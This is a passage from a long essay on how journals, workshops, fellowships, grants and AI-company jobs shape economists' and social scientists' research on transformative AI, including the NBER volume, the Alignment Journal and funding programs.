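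Others have kept their speculation separate from their journal articles. Alex Imas, a behavioral economist, writes a Substack called *Ghosts of Electricity* alongside academic research. In an interview with empiricrafting, Imas discusses models in which AI could shrink the economy because demand collapses. Imas is evidently willing to discuss such ideas publicly. But we can't tell from a blog whether the writer changed their mind about AI or had held the same views for years and found somewhere to publish them.

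The bigger problem with career histories is survivorship bias. Suppose a student in 2018 wants to write her dissertation on the end of paid work. Her adviser winces, she switches to minimum wages, and she gets a good job as a labor economist. Nothing on her CV shows that she was ever interested in AI. If nine students do this and a tenth persists and succeeds, a journalist looking for economists who study transformative AI will find only the tenth, who may truthfully report that colleagues were supportive. People who persisted and failed are also hard to find, because many have left the profession.

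Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing whom to study before knowing what happened to them. Doctoral applicants write statements about what they hope to study, and universities keep at least some of these statements. A department could identify everyone who mentioned advanced AI in 2018, see who was still working on it five years later, and ask the others why they stopped. Some will have lost interest or found a better question, as students do with every topic, so the study would need to compare them with applicants who mentioned another topic, such as climate change.

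### Reading "We Must Act Now"

The July 2026 statement is the most visible sign of change. Its organizers, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham, were all already working on the subject. The laureates who signed include Acemoglu and, according to The Decoder, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke. The number of signatories grew from just over 200 to almost 2,000 within two days of publication, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ranged from Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, and included technology executives.

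Journalists inferred a lot from the statement. Fortune (2026) took it as an admission that economists are working without the information they need, and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* said the skeptics had "blinked".

The 88-word text commits its signatories to little. In three hedged sentences, it says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, and that it could bring both job losses and higher living standards. The fourth sentence calls on economists, governments and the technology industry to start studying what such AI would do to the economy, and to steer it so that it "complements humans". An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects it to add one point to growth could sign this without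 changing either forecast. Axios attributes the broad support to the text being "tight and vague".

Acemoglu is the best-known economist to have forecast small gains from AI, so he is the obvious test of whether skeptics changed their minds. He said he signed because AI needs redirecting, and he wrote on X that the current focus on AGI amounts to an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. One can hold that view and still expect small productivity gains, so his signature isn't evidence that he now expects a transformation.

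Refusing to sign is no better as a measure of disbelief. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked the statement but granted that AI might have big effects. He objected to policymakers steering a technology before they know what they're doing. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* is by someone who has written about the subject with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years, and who edited the statement's text but declined to sign it. If even a hostile economist concedes in passing that AI might have big effects, famous economists can now say that it might transform the economy without much risk to their reputation.

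Economists' beliefs may have changed too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press article saying that economists are "starting to take seriously" the possibility that AI will disrupt the job market. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate expert panel from February 2026. That panel gave rapid progress a higher probability, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month before the statement, half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. So economists seem to have become more impressed by the technology without expecting much more from it economically, and a drop in the risks of speaking out explains the statement better than a widespread change in beliefs does.

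The jump from 200 to almost 2,000 names may not be a preference cascade, though it looks like one. Most people couldn't have signed before the statement came out on Monday, and many would have signed that day if they had been the first to hear of it. The signatories' ranks would be better evidence. If fear had kept people quiet, the early names should be mostly tenured, with assistant professors joining once the list was long enough that they wouldn't stand out. There is at least one exception. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) names Roshni Raveendhran, an assistant professor at Korinek's business school, among the initial signatories. She works at the same school as an organizer and studies technology and the future of work, which probably made signing easier. The list is public, so anyone with a few days to look up job titles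 and saved copies of the page could check whether she was typical.

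## Conferences, edited volumes and new journals

A scholar who heeds *We Must Act Now* and writes a paper on transformative AI still needs somewhere to publish it. One way to avoid editors who find the premise absurd is to write for conferences, edited volumes and themed journal issues, whose organizers have already accepted the premise and choose a subject before they see any papers. A new journal about aligning superintelligent AI with human values also opened to submissions in October 2026.

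### The NBER workshop

At the NBER's Stanford workshop in September 2025, each paper got fifty minutes, with twenty for the author, ten for a discussant and twenty for the audience. A discussant reads the paper beforehand and criticizes it in front of everyone.

The organizers at Stanford had told the authors to assume that transformative AI exists, so a discussant couldn't reasonably dismiss a paper by saying that AI will never get that far. Nobody there had to say how likely transformative AI was, whereas Growiec and Prettner had to defend their probabilities to referees.

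Some authors used this freedom well. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood worked out how a government could raise money as wage income disappears. It would first shift taxes from labor to consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. In their model, the best tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the AI is. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet showed that AI could damage the supply of information by being too good at distributing it. For example, if a chatbot gives away the findings of a newspaper's year-long investigation, the newspaper may not earn enough to pay for another.

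Other authors studied questions closer to the present. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre identified 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative work, who would cope worst with losing their jobs to AI. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz examined how GDP statistics miss free digital services and improvements in quality. Both subjects are useful, but they require few speculative assumptions. Some economists evidently prefer to study things they can measure even when no editor discourages bolder work, so gatekeepers can't be the only reason it is scarce.

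The workshop also sped up publication. Agrawal and colleagues' introduction was available as an NBER chapter in 2025, and the University of Chicago Press published the book in 2026. Leading economics journals usually take much longer to publish papers.

### Printed criticism and no recommendations

Every chapter in the book comes with a discussant's comment. Bryan (2025), a comment on the chapter about AI agents, has its own page and citation. Journals usually show a referee's objections only to the author and the editors, but these comments are public, so anyone who finds Restrepo's assumptions extreme can read the comment by Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian. They let editors print a speculative chapter without seeming to endorse all of it. But a discussant, unlike a referee, normally can't hold a chapter back until the author fixes a mistake.

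The NBER's guidelines don't allow policy recommendations, but in practice researchers can publish estimates with clear policy implications as long as they don't tell Congress to act on them. For example, Charles Jones calculates in his chapter that the best level of spending on reducing AI's existential risk probably exceeds 1% of GDP a year, with a baseline estimate of around 16%. Agrawal and colleagues come close to breaking the rule when they credit Korinek and Lockwood with "concrete policy solutions".

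The rule probably makes the subject safer for cautious economists, because calculating a tax's effects is ordinary professional work, unlike campaigning for the tax. Authors who wanted to give advice soon had another outlet in *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays on the same subject released in December 2025 by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. Korinek, Lockwood, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Betsey Stevenson wrote for both this collection and the NBER volume. Agrawal and Gans's NBER chapter, written with Avi Goldfarb, models AI as a sudden supply of genius. According to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*, their essay in the Stanford collection uses the same idea to discuss regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules.

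### Who gets invited

According to the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* (2025), NBER conferences are by invitation. For this workshop, the organizers gave authors an assignment instead of choosing among finished papers. This removes the risk of desk rejection because the organizers commit to an author before the paper is written.

An estimate shows what this is worth. Suppose an assistant professor has three years left before her tenure decision and a paper that any given journal has a 10% chance of accepting. If each rejection takes four months and a successful submission takes eighteen, she has time to try five journals. Her chance of an acceptance is:

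1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 0.41

A guaranteed chapter is therefore the better choice if her department values it at more than about two fifths of an article. A sociology department might value it that highly, but an economics department that wants top-five papers probably wouldn't.

Tenured professors don't have to make this calculation, and they are also more likely to be invited, because organizers who can't read a paper in advance have to go by the author's record. The book edited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has 16 chapters and 33 authors. Each of the three editors co-wrote one chapter. The four people who wrote a chapter alone (Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones, Restrepo and Stevenson) were all established economists, and another contributor, Stiglitz, has a Nobel Prize. Younger scholars mostly contributed as co-authors. Peyman Shahidi and Benjamin Manning, for example, were doctoral students at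 MIT, and one of their three co-authors was John Horton, a professor there.

The same people also judged each other's work. Agrawal and Goldfarb each co-wrote one chapter and commented on another. Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, who was also a discussant, lead the NBER initiative behind the workshop. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the people involved know the subject. But an unknown assistant professor with the same tax model as Korinek and Lockwood would have had to send it to a journal.

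The NBER does hold more open events. The call for a 2026 conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed early-career scholars and people without an NBER affiliation. Its topics included inequality, the macroeconomic effects of AI and national security, so a paper on transformative AI could have fitted. However, applicants had to upload a completed paper by 4 June, so they had to do the work before knowing whether it would be accepted. In 2020 Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and Tucker organized a *Young Scholars Workshop on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* over Zoom. Repeating it and asking participants to suspend disbelief about transformative AI would be cheap, and would reach people who tend not to be invited to other events.

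A workshop could help a junior economist even if her department ignored the resulting chapter. At an event like the one at Stanford, she would present her work to senior professors, some of whom might later write letters for her tenure case.

### Themed issues in the other disciplines

The NBER volume does not address most of the political scientists' questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include geoeconomics among their nine Grand Challenges, but none of the sixteen chapters is mainly about rivalry between states. The chapter on how people would find meaning without work is by an economist, Stevenson.

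Political scientists and sociologists could instead use themed issues, in which a journal publishes a set of papers on a subject chosen by a guest editor. Cambridge University Press' *Aims & scope* describes the process at a journal on AI, culture and society. Guest editors propose themes, and the editors-in-chief choose among the proposals after consulting colleagues, partly on how timely and original they are. The guest editor invites some papers and finds the rest through an open call, which typically lasts three to six months.

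The main advantage for an author is that nobody can reject her paper as outside the journal's scope. The open call also gives people without connections a chance. But three to six months is rarely long enough to write a paper from scratch, so a call on transformative AI would favor the few people who already have a draft.

Recent special issues have been about existing AI. Cambridge University Press' *Call for papers* lists issues on generative AI in the cultural industries, language models, archives, empirical AI ethics and how different disciplines study AI together. This may not be the editors' fault. A sociologist could propose an issue on life after paid work, but she would need perhaps eight contributors, and few sociologists write about the subject.

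A guest editor's views matter more than an ordinary editor's because one person or a small team shapes the whole special issue. An issue whose editors expected superintelligence by 2030 could be as one-sided as *First Monday*'s issue on AI and power.

### Review without a journal

The Unjournal separates reviewing a paper from publishing it. According to *Research candidates for evaluation*, it commissions public evaluations of research in economics, quantitative social science and forecasting, including work on AI governance and catastrophic risks. Anyone can suggest a paper, and the team decides which ones to evaluate. Sciety, a site that describes groups reviewing preprints, reports that The Unjournal pays its reviewers and usually lets them choose whether to sign their reviews. It also reports that authors can submit their work to a journal at any point.

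Public evaluation would suit an economist whose paper has been desk-rejected several times without a proper referee report. She could add two specialists' evaluations to her website while she keeps trying journals. The evaluations would also help a hiring committee that wanted to judge the paper itself, as Heckman and Moktan recommend, but couldn't follow its model. The risk is that a harsh evaluation stays public, whereas a journal's referee report usually stays private. Other people can also request an evaluation of her paper, so she may not get to decide whether to take that risk.

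### The Alignment Journal

The most ambitious new venue is the Alignment Journal, which is peer-reviewed and charges authors nothing. In September 2026 it began inviting selected authors to submit, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. Donors who support AI safety provide most of its funding.

Its founders think that reviewers are slow and careless because nobody rewards them. In a tentative plan from before the launch, the Alignment Journal proposed the following payments:

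| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | Doubles the base |
| Each week before the four-week deadline | $100 |
| Writing the public summary | $300 |

A reviewer of a twenty-page paper would earn $600 for an adequate report sent after three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent report sent after two weeks plus the summary. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

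The public summary, which the founders call a reviewer abstract, may be the best idea for speculative research. One reviewer of each accepted paper describes its strengths and weaknesses for potential readers. The founders tried this at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference. Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a paper on decision theory, warned that readers who wanted new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", but explained why the paper's concepts could still be useful. A reviewer of a scenario paper could similarly warn that growth explodes only if AI can replace people in nearly every task, to help keep journalists from reporting the explosion as a forecast.

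Under the same plan, researchers whose papers were rejected could publish their exchange with the reviewers. If other journals did this, there would be much better evidence on whether referees object to a paper's premise or to its quality. The journal also lists papers under review so that specialists can volunteer to review them. Readers can then easily infer a later rejection, which could discourage researchers close to a tenure decision from submitting.

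In October 2026, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review. None had all the reviewers it needed, and two had no reviewers. Paying reviewers had not immediately attracted enough of them, but the journal had only just launched, so this is little evidence of whether payment works.

The journal also plans to use AI to find mistakes that an editor can check and to suggest reviewers from neighboring fields. The Alignment Journal describes earlier experiments, including one in which AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI-written review for each of 22,977 submissions. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the biggest gaps in finding technical errors. The AI was weak at judging novelty and significance. A tool like this would probably have caught the error in Cunningham's draft about doubling the workforce, but it would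 help much less in deciding whether an economy without wages is worth an article.

### Would it publish social science?

Some of the Alignment Journal's standards seem well suited to scenario analysis. It seeks claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and Restrepo's result about labor's share of income meets that standard. The journal also welcomes work in game theory, moral philosophy, social choice theory (the study of how to combine people's preferences) and mechanism design (the study of how to write rules for self-interested people).

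One of the four papers under review in October shows what could fit. It imagines an AI agent that needs permission to act and a panel of AI reviewers, each of which approves a proposal only if it prefers the result to some safe default. None of the reviewers has quite the same interests as the person they work for. If approval has to be unanimous, the person is safe when her gain from any proposal can be written as:

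G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + s

G is the person's gain, g₁ and g₂ are the first two reviewers' gains, and the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) and s must all be zero or positive. Suppose one reviewer cares only about cost, another only about safety, and the person cares about both. Neither reviewer has the same goals as her, but anything they both accept is good for her. A political scientist who studies vetoes in legislatures would recognize this kind of argument and could have written the paper.

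Most social science research on transformative AI would still fall outside the journal's scope. The journal requires an advance in understanding AI itself and says it is currently unlikely to review papers on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI. It would probably desk-reject Restrepo's model of wages, Chan and colleagues' review about people without jobs, and Noy and Noy's hypothetical study of institutions for an intelligence explosion.

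This could change, because the journal says its topics depend on its editors' expertise and that the board will grow. None of the eight senior editors is primarily an economist, political scientist or sociologist. The closest is Seth Lazar, the philosopher who co-wrote *AGI and Democracy*. Adding one economist who knows growth theory would make work like Restrepo's much easier to review.

### What committees are likely to count

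The following are rough estimates, based on what each discipline usually rewards:

| Line on a CV | Economics | Political science and sociology |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter in the NBER volume | Some credit, far below a top-five article | Some credit, below a book or a leading article |
| Article in a themed issue | Depends on the journal | Close to the journal's other articles |
| Evaluation by The Unjournal | Almost none by itself | Almost none by itself |
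| Article in the Alignment Journal | Little for now | Little for now, perhaps more in a department that works with computer scientists |

The Alignment Journal planned to give each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite, and to obtain a serial number for the journal. These identifiers help a committee find a paper but don't show whether it is good. New journals usually earn trust slowly, through the people who publish in them and, at many universities, through citation statistics.

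### A journal for transformative AI

Some people who want more of this research have proposed a journal covering all of transformative AI, which could publish the papers on wages, states and families that the Alignment Journal is likely to decline. One of them insisted that it be mainstream and listed in Scopus and Clarivate's indexes, which many universities use to decide which journals to recognize.

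Indexing would take time. The best-known citation statistic, Clarivate's impact factor, works like this:

impact factor for 2029 = citations in 2029 to articles from 2027 and 2028 ÷ number of those articles

A journal that published its first article in January 2027 would get its first full impact factor in 2030. An assistant professor who started in 2026 would come up for tenure around 2032, having spent most of her probation not knowing whether the journal would count.

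The more serious objection is that a specialist journal could isolate the subject. Its referees might all have learned the same arguments from the same forums, and growth economists might never read it. Editors at general economics journals could also use it as an excuse to turn papers away, by recommending that authors submit there instead.

The danger of isolation is probably smaller in economics than it sounds. The top five journals matter so much for tenure that ambitious economists would keep trying them first, and a new journal would mostly receive papers that those journals had rejected. Economists now spend years submitting such papers to one unsuitable journal after another, or leave them on a preprint server. Isolation is a bigger concern in sociology and political science, where careers depend less on five particular journals and a specialist journal could draw good papers away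 from general ones.

A specialist journal could also make papers comparable despite the lack of standard definitions that Cunningham complained about. General journals can't easily do this. The specialist journal's editors could require every author to state which tasks AI performs in the scenario, how easily it replaces people in the rest, and how the results change with those assumptions. Readers could then at least see where two papers that predicted opposite futures disagreed.

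A new journal's editors would largely determine whether outsiders paid attention to it. One person suggested calling it *The Journal of Existential Risk of AI*. Another thought that too niche and preferred *The Journal of Transformative AI*, which would publish a variety of views. The second proposal is better, because a journal that assumed catastrophe was likely would lose the skeptics whose criticism it most needed. An economist who doubted the whole subject would have a reason to read the journal if Narayanan and Kapoor could publish there alongside Growiec, and if some of its editors also worked for general journals.

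## Fellowships, grants and jobs outside universities

A grant or fellowship can help a researcher within months, while a new journal might not earn an impact factor until 2030. It can pay for her time, introduce her to colleagues who take the subject seriously, or give her data that universities don't have. But it can't make a tenure committee value the resulting work. A job outside academia avoids this problem because the employer decides what counts as good work.

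### What extra time is worth

Extra time is most valuable to a researcher whose tenure clock hasn't started. With a 6% chance of acceptance at each journal and four months for each rejection, an economist who starts submitting a paper on the first day of a tenure-track job has a 58% chance of getting it accepted within six years. If she starts two years earlier, as a postdoctoral fellow, her chance rises to 71% because she has time to try more journals. Some departments give less credit for work done before hiring, which would reduce the benefit.

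In 2025 the payments company Stripe launched a fellowship in the economics of AI for graduate students and early-career researchers. It offered each fellow at least $10,000, a conference with leading economists and possible access to data from Stripe and its customers (Halperin 2025, *Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship*). Graduate students could ask for more money to buy out a term of teaching. Applicants didn't need a project or any background in the economics of AI. A term without teaching helps a fellow finish a draft sooner, but it doesn't shorten the two years or more that a leading economics journal may take to accept the paper.

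Stripe's program preferred forward-looking research on transformative AI, but it also wanted work that "merits publication in top journals". If Noy and Noy are right about what those journals accept, fellows had an incentive to build a growth model rather than study institutions.

### Posts at universities

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Full-Time Postdoctoral Fellow* post is unusual because transformative AI is the main subject of the job. Possible topics include explosive growth, shifts in political power, and AI's effects on international security. The lab asked for peer-reviewed publications or working papers, which helps people whose research hasn't yet been accepted by a journal. But the fellow's priority would be a project led by Erik Brynjolfsson, and the lab wanted extensive experience in economic theory. That requirement almost certainly rules out a sociologist who does interviews,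 though a political scientist who builds formal models might qualify.

The University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) reaches more disciplines. According to Cole, it runs scenario planning workshops across the university, where faculty and students from every field consider how AI would affect their subject. A sociologist there could therefore start thinking about life after paid work without first finding a journal open to the topic.

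EconTAI started small. The University of Virginia's *Manager, Economics of Transformative AI Initiative* advertised a part-time job at $30,000 to $40,000. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records a $109,564 grant for Anton Korinek's research there. That is useful for one professor but wouldn't pay for two years of a postdoc at Stanford's rate, even before benefits.

Other academic programs focus mostly on existing AI. UChicago invited fellows for the spring quarter of 2026 to design experiments on AI in the workplace. The Ellison Institute of Technology sought two postdoctoral fellows to study the economic implications of AI and robotics, a description broad enough to cover research on either existing or transformative AI.

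### Fellowships and grants from the AI safety field

Political scientists have more choice outside universities. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, runs three-month fellowships in London. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* let fellows choose their own topic after two weeks exploring the field with a supervisor. The result could be a journal article, a report, an op-ed or a blog post. AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026* lists political science and economics among the backgrounds GovAI accepts, and mentions visa sponsorship.

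GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* was open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States, and some Washington professionals could do it part-time. GovAI also has a London track for people who don't want to do traditional research. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, outside partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute proposed some of the projects in summer 2026. This makes the track a good way to try out a policy job, though it does little to build a publication list. Applicants have to apply early, since GovAI set a deadline of 22 November 2026 for a fellowship that begins in June 2027.

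PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has brought natural and social scientists into AI alignment research. It suits researchers who want to apply ideas from their own discipline to AI systems better than those who want to study how AI affects families or governments.

The UK government funds alignment research on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The overall success rate was therefore about 7%, close to the acceptance rate at a top-five economics journal. The institute helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before the final decision, whereas an author whose paper is desk-rejected by a journal may receive only a form letter.

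One of the grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who are applying mechanism design to the control of AI systems. Part of the project is about memory, because a designer can make an AI system forget something on purpose. For example, a company could send an AI agent to inspect a trade secret, decide whether to buy it, and then forget what it saw, which a human buyer can't credibly promise to do. This problem is new to economic theory, and Bergemann and Morris can study it with methods that theory journals already respect. The program only funds research on alignment, so an economist who wanted to study taxation after the end of paid work would have to look elsewhere for money.

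EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which opened in August 2026, takes applications at any time from individuals and organizations, and covers policy analysis and forecasting. Most of the money is for reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Other subjects, such as how people could flourish after the transition to transformative AI, are eligible but will get a small minority of the grants. A political scientist who studies how states could govern AGI therefore has a better chance of a grant than a sociologist who studies how marriage would change if people no longer worked.

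The fund began with about $1 million. EA Funds says its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 each. At that average, the new fund's starting money would cover about 23 grants. The fund also sees risk differently from most academics. It says applicants need quick answers because people who can't get funding in time may settle for "safer options", such as a PhD.

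### Money from AI companies

AI companies also pay outside researchers. Google's *AI and economy researchers* each receive unrestricted funding, computing resources and early access to its most advanced models. One of them, Angela Aristidou of University College London, studies how small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. The latest group at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute is multidisciplinary and also focuses on adoption. Anthropic's Economic Futures program supports independent research institutions, and the first question on Anthropic's list is how quickly AI creates jobs compared with how quickly it destroys them. Researchers can study these important questions without assuming that AI will do most human work.

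Anthropic (2026) invites fellows to work on the bolder research agenda of its in-house think tank, the Anthropic Institute. Several of the agenda's questions belong to political science or sociology. One is what governments and companies would need in an AI crisis, by analogy with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Another is how to test company leaders, boards and governments with a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. A third is how people would find meaning if paid work became less central to their lives, and what we can learn from populations in which work was scarce or optional. This last question is close to the subject of Chan and colleagues' review at Google DeepMind.

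| Program | Length | Pay or grant | Political scientists and sociologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford postdoc | Two years | $85,000–90,000 a year | Only with strong economic theory |
| Stripe fellowship (2025) | Not fixed | $10,000 or more | Yes, if they study the economics of AI |
| GovAI research fellowship, London (2026) | Three months | £12,000 | Political scientists by name |
| GovAI fellowship, Washington (2026) | Three months | $21,000 | Best for those who work on AI policy |
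| UK Alignment Project | Depends on the project | Share of £27 million | Only for research on alignment |
| Transformative AI Fund | Depends on the project | Usually $10,000–150,000 | Yes, mainly for work on catastrophic risk |
| Google's researchers | Not fixed | $100,000 | Mostly for research on existing AI |
| Anthropic Institute fellowship | Four months | Funded | Several questions suit both |

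These programs suit sociologists least. Sociologists could apply to at least three of them, but none focuses mainly on sociology, and a three- or four-month fellowship is short for anyone who does interviews or fieldwork.

### What participants do afterwards

Public evidence about what these programs achieve consists mostly of individual careers. UVA Economics hired Basil Halperin, who led the Stripe fellowship and co-wrote the paper on interest rates and transformative AI, as a tenure-track assistant professor. So at least one economics department was willing to hire a junior scholar known for this subject. But Korinek works in that department, and Halperin ran the fellowship rather than receiving it.

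Without a comparison group, even a complete list of alumni jobs would show little about a fellowship's effect, because people apply when the subject already interests them. Suppose twelve of twenty fellows still study transformative AI two years later. If ten of the twenty applicants who narrowly missed a place also do, the fellowship raised the share from 50% to 60%.

The UK's Alignment Project could make this comparison because 41 applicants reached its shortlist but didn't receive a grant. But if about 40% of both groups would have stayed in the field without a grant, the comparison could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 28 percentage points. The winners also had better proposals on average, which would explain some of any difference. A fairer test would fund the best proposals outright, reject the worst, and choose among the rest by lottery.

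EA Funds may provide some evidence soon, since it promised a first quarterly report by the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge it by those reports. Giving What We Can evaluated the old fund in 2023 but doesn't think its conclusion applies to the new one, because the new fund has different managers and a slightly different remit (*Effective Altruism Funds*).

Nobody can yet say whether Noy and Noy were right that early-career programs would achieve little. The Global Priorities Institute, whose scholarships they had in mind, closed in 2025, so there will be no later scholars whose careers could test the prediction. Students who joined Stripe's first group won't face tenure decisions until the 2030s.

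One of the assumptions behind the prediction has already changed, however. Noy and Noy argued that this research was a bad career move for a student who wanted a tenure-track job. How bad depends on what else she could do:

cost of the risky topic = fall in her chance of tenure × (value of tenure − value of her next best job)

Suppose a social scientist values tenure at 100, and writing about transformative AI cuts her chance of it from 50% to 35%. If her next best job is worth 40 to her, choosing the topic lowers the expected value of her career by 9. If an AI company would give her a job worth 90, the drop is only 1.5. Fellowships may therefore attract more people to the subject than Noy and Noy expected. But they wanted professors to do this work, and the new jobs are mostly outside universities.

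### Why economists join AI companies

Tenured professors are taking these jobs too. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent academic economists since May. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, while Charles Jones of Stanford and Korinek went to Anthropic. All three are on leave, so they can return to their universities.

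Anthropic's job posting *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* offers $300,000 to $405,000 a year, three to five times the salary of Stanford's postdoc. The economist would model growth, income distribution and economic governance in scenarios that "most of the profession has not yet modeled seriously", and publish the forecasts. Candidates should have a research record that treats transformative AI as a live question, so a paper that a university hiring committee might find eccentric would help an applicant here.

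Korinek has already published speculative work from inside Anthropic. The company's *What will our economic future look like?* is an interactive model based on a 2026 technical report by him and colleagues. Readers enter their own predictions about what AI will be able to do and see the model's projections for American growth and unemployment. This addresses the objection that scenarios depend on the author's assumptions, since skeptics can change some of those assumptions.

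Economists inside a company may also influence what it builds. In The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), Peter McCrory describes an attempt to steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Economists call this directed technical change, and Acemoglu has long argued for it. McCrory didn't know whether it was possible, but said his team could find out. An outside professor can recommend this but can't test it on a leading AI company's products.

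Jobs at AI companies also give researchers access to data. Staff see models months before the public does, and they can watch AI change their own work. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), co-written with Bharat Chandar of Stanford, cites OpenAI's figure that its median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labor. AI companies are therefore one of the best places for an economist to study when AI research will start to speed itself up.

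The data are less useful for other questions. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, pushed the company to share figures on how people use ChatGPT. But she told Tiku that economists can't tell from such figures whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. The worker may never have used ChatGPT, and a client in another country makes the decision. To study job losses, economists also need records from employers and governments, which a professor is as likely to get as an AI company is.

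### Independence and freedom to publish

The main drawback of joining a company is that it may decide what its researchers can publish. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Carson chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of other leading AI companies, so he is unlikely to invent a complaint about the industry.

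OpenAI has had public disputes over publishing research. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. The article also describes Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, as having run into trouble over research he wanted to publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called the post he was leaving "essentially my dream job".

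AI companies publish some unwelcome findings. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, says its research improves the world's data even when the results reflect badly on AI, and in its agenda the institute promises to report how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own work. But readers can't tell from published papers how much a company has held back. If a company's economists complete ten studies, four of which find that AI harms workers, and managers block two of those four, the public sees eight studies. All eight may be accurate, but only 25% of them find harm, compared with 40% of the studies completed.

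A company could address the suspicion that it withholds studies by listing each one publicly before its economists know the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Outsiders could then count the studies that were never published. Economists with good offers from several companies are well placed to ask for this public listing in their contracts.

Tenured professors on leave have some protection because they can resign from a company and return to a secure job. A new PhD who joins a company has no such job, and may also own stock options that would lose value if her findings hurt the company. She may learn to avoid certain questions even if her employer never censors her.

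The prospect of a job can influence people who never take one. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Tiku that most people on his former office floor at MIT had considered working for Anthropic someday. A doctoral student who hopes to work there might soften a recommendation to regulate the company. Casper has publicly ruled out ever working for a large technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill prompted this decision by claiming that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some link to the industry.

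Hiring can also narrow the range of opinion. Anthropic's job posting discourages applicants who regard its scenarios as "speculation to be hedged against". It makes sense to hire people who want to do the job, but a team selected this way is less likely to include someone who thinks that clinical trials and slow-moving organizations will keep economic growth near 2.5%. Someone with that view might still take part in a university seminar.

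### Who teaches the next students

A professor on leave usually stops teaching, and few people can take over a course on the economics of transformative AI. Chandar and Frazier, who have watched colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas leave for AI companies, worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Students leave too, so universities may have trouble replacing the professors. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that there isn't "an endless bench" of experts whom both the public and other specialists trust. She expects the companies' new hires to push for more data, but thinks the public will lose out if those experts can't speak freely.

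Organizations that evaluate AI systems offer a middle course between universities and AI companies. METR's *Tom Cunningham* describes Cunningham's career from an assistant professorship in Stockholm to Facebook, Twitter, OpenAI's economic research team and then METR. METR doesn't sell AI systems, so it has less to lose from an alarming result. Cunningham can also write about superintelligence there without worrying about a tenure committee. But METR has few staff for the number of questions it faces, and Joel Becker describes such groups as being in "a frankly insane state of triage".

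Becker finds it remarkable that so many of the most influential economists of AI are former academics or would otherwise have become academics, and asks readers to imagine the same of monetary policy. Central banks employ large numbers of economists, but many of them publish in journals, and some return to universities to teach what they learned. AI companies have only recently started hiring senior economists, and it is too early to tell whether Jones, Imas and Korinek will publish in journals or return to universities.
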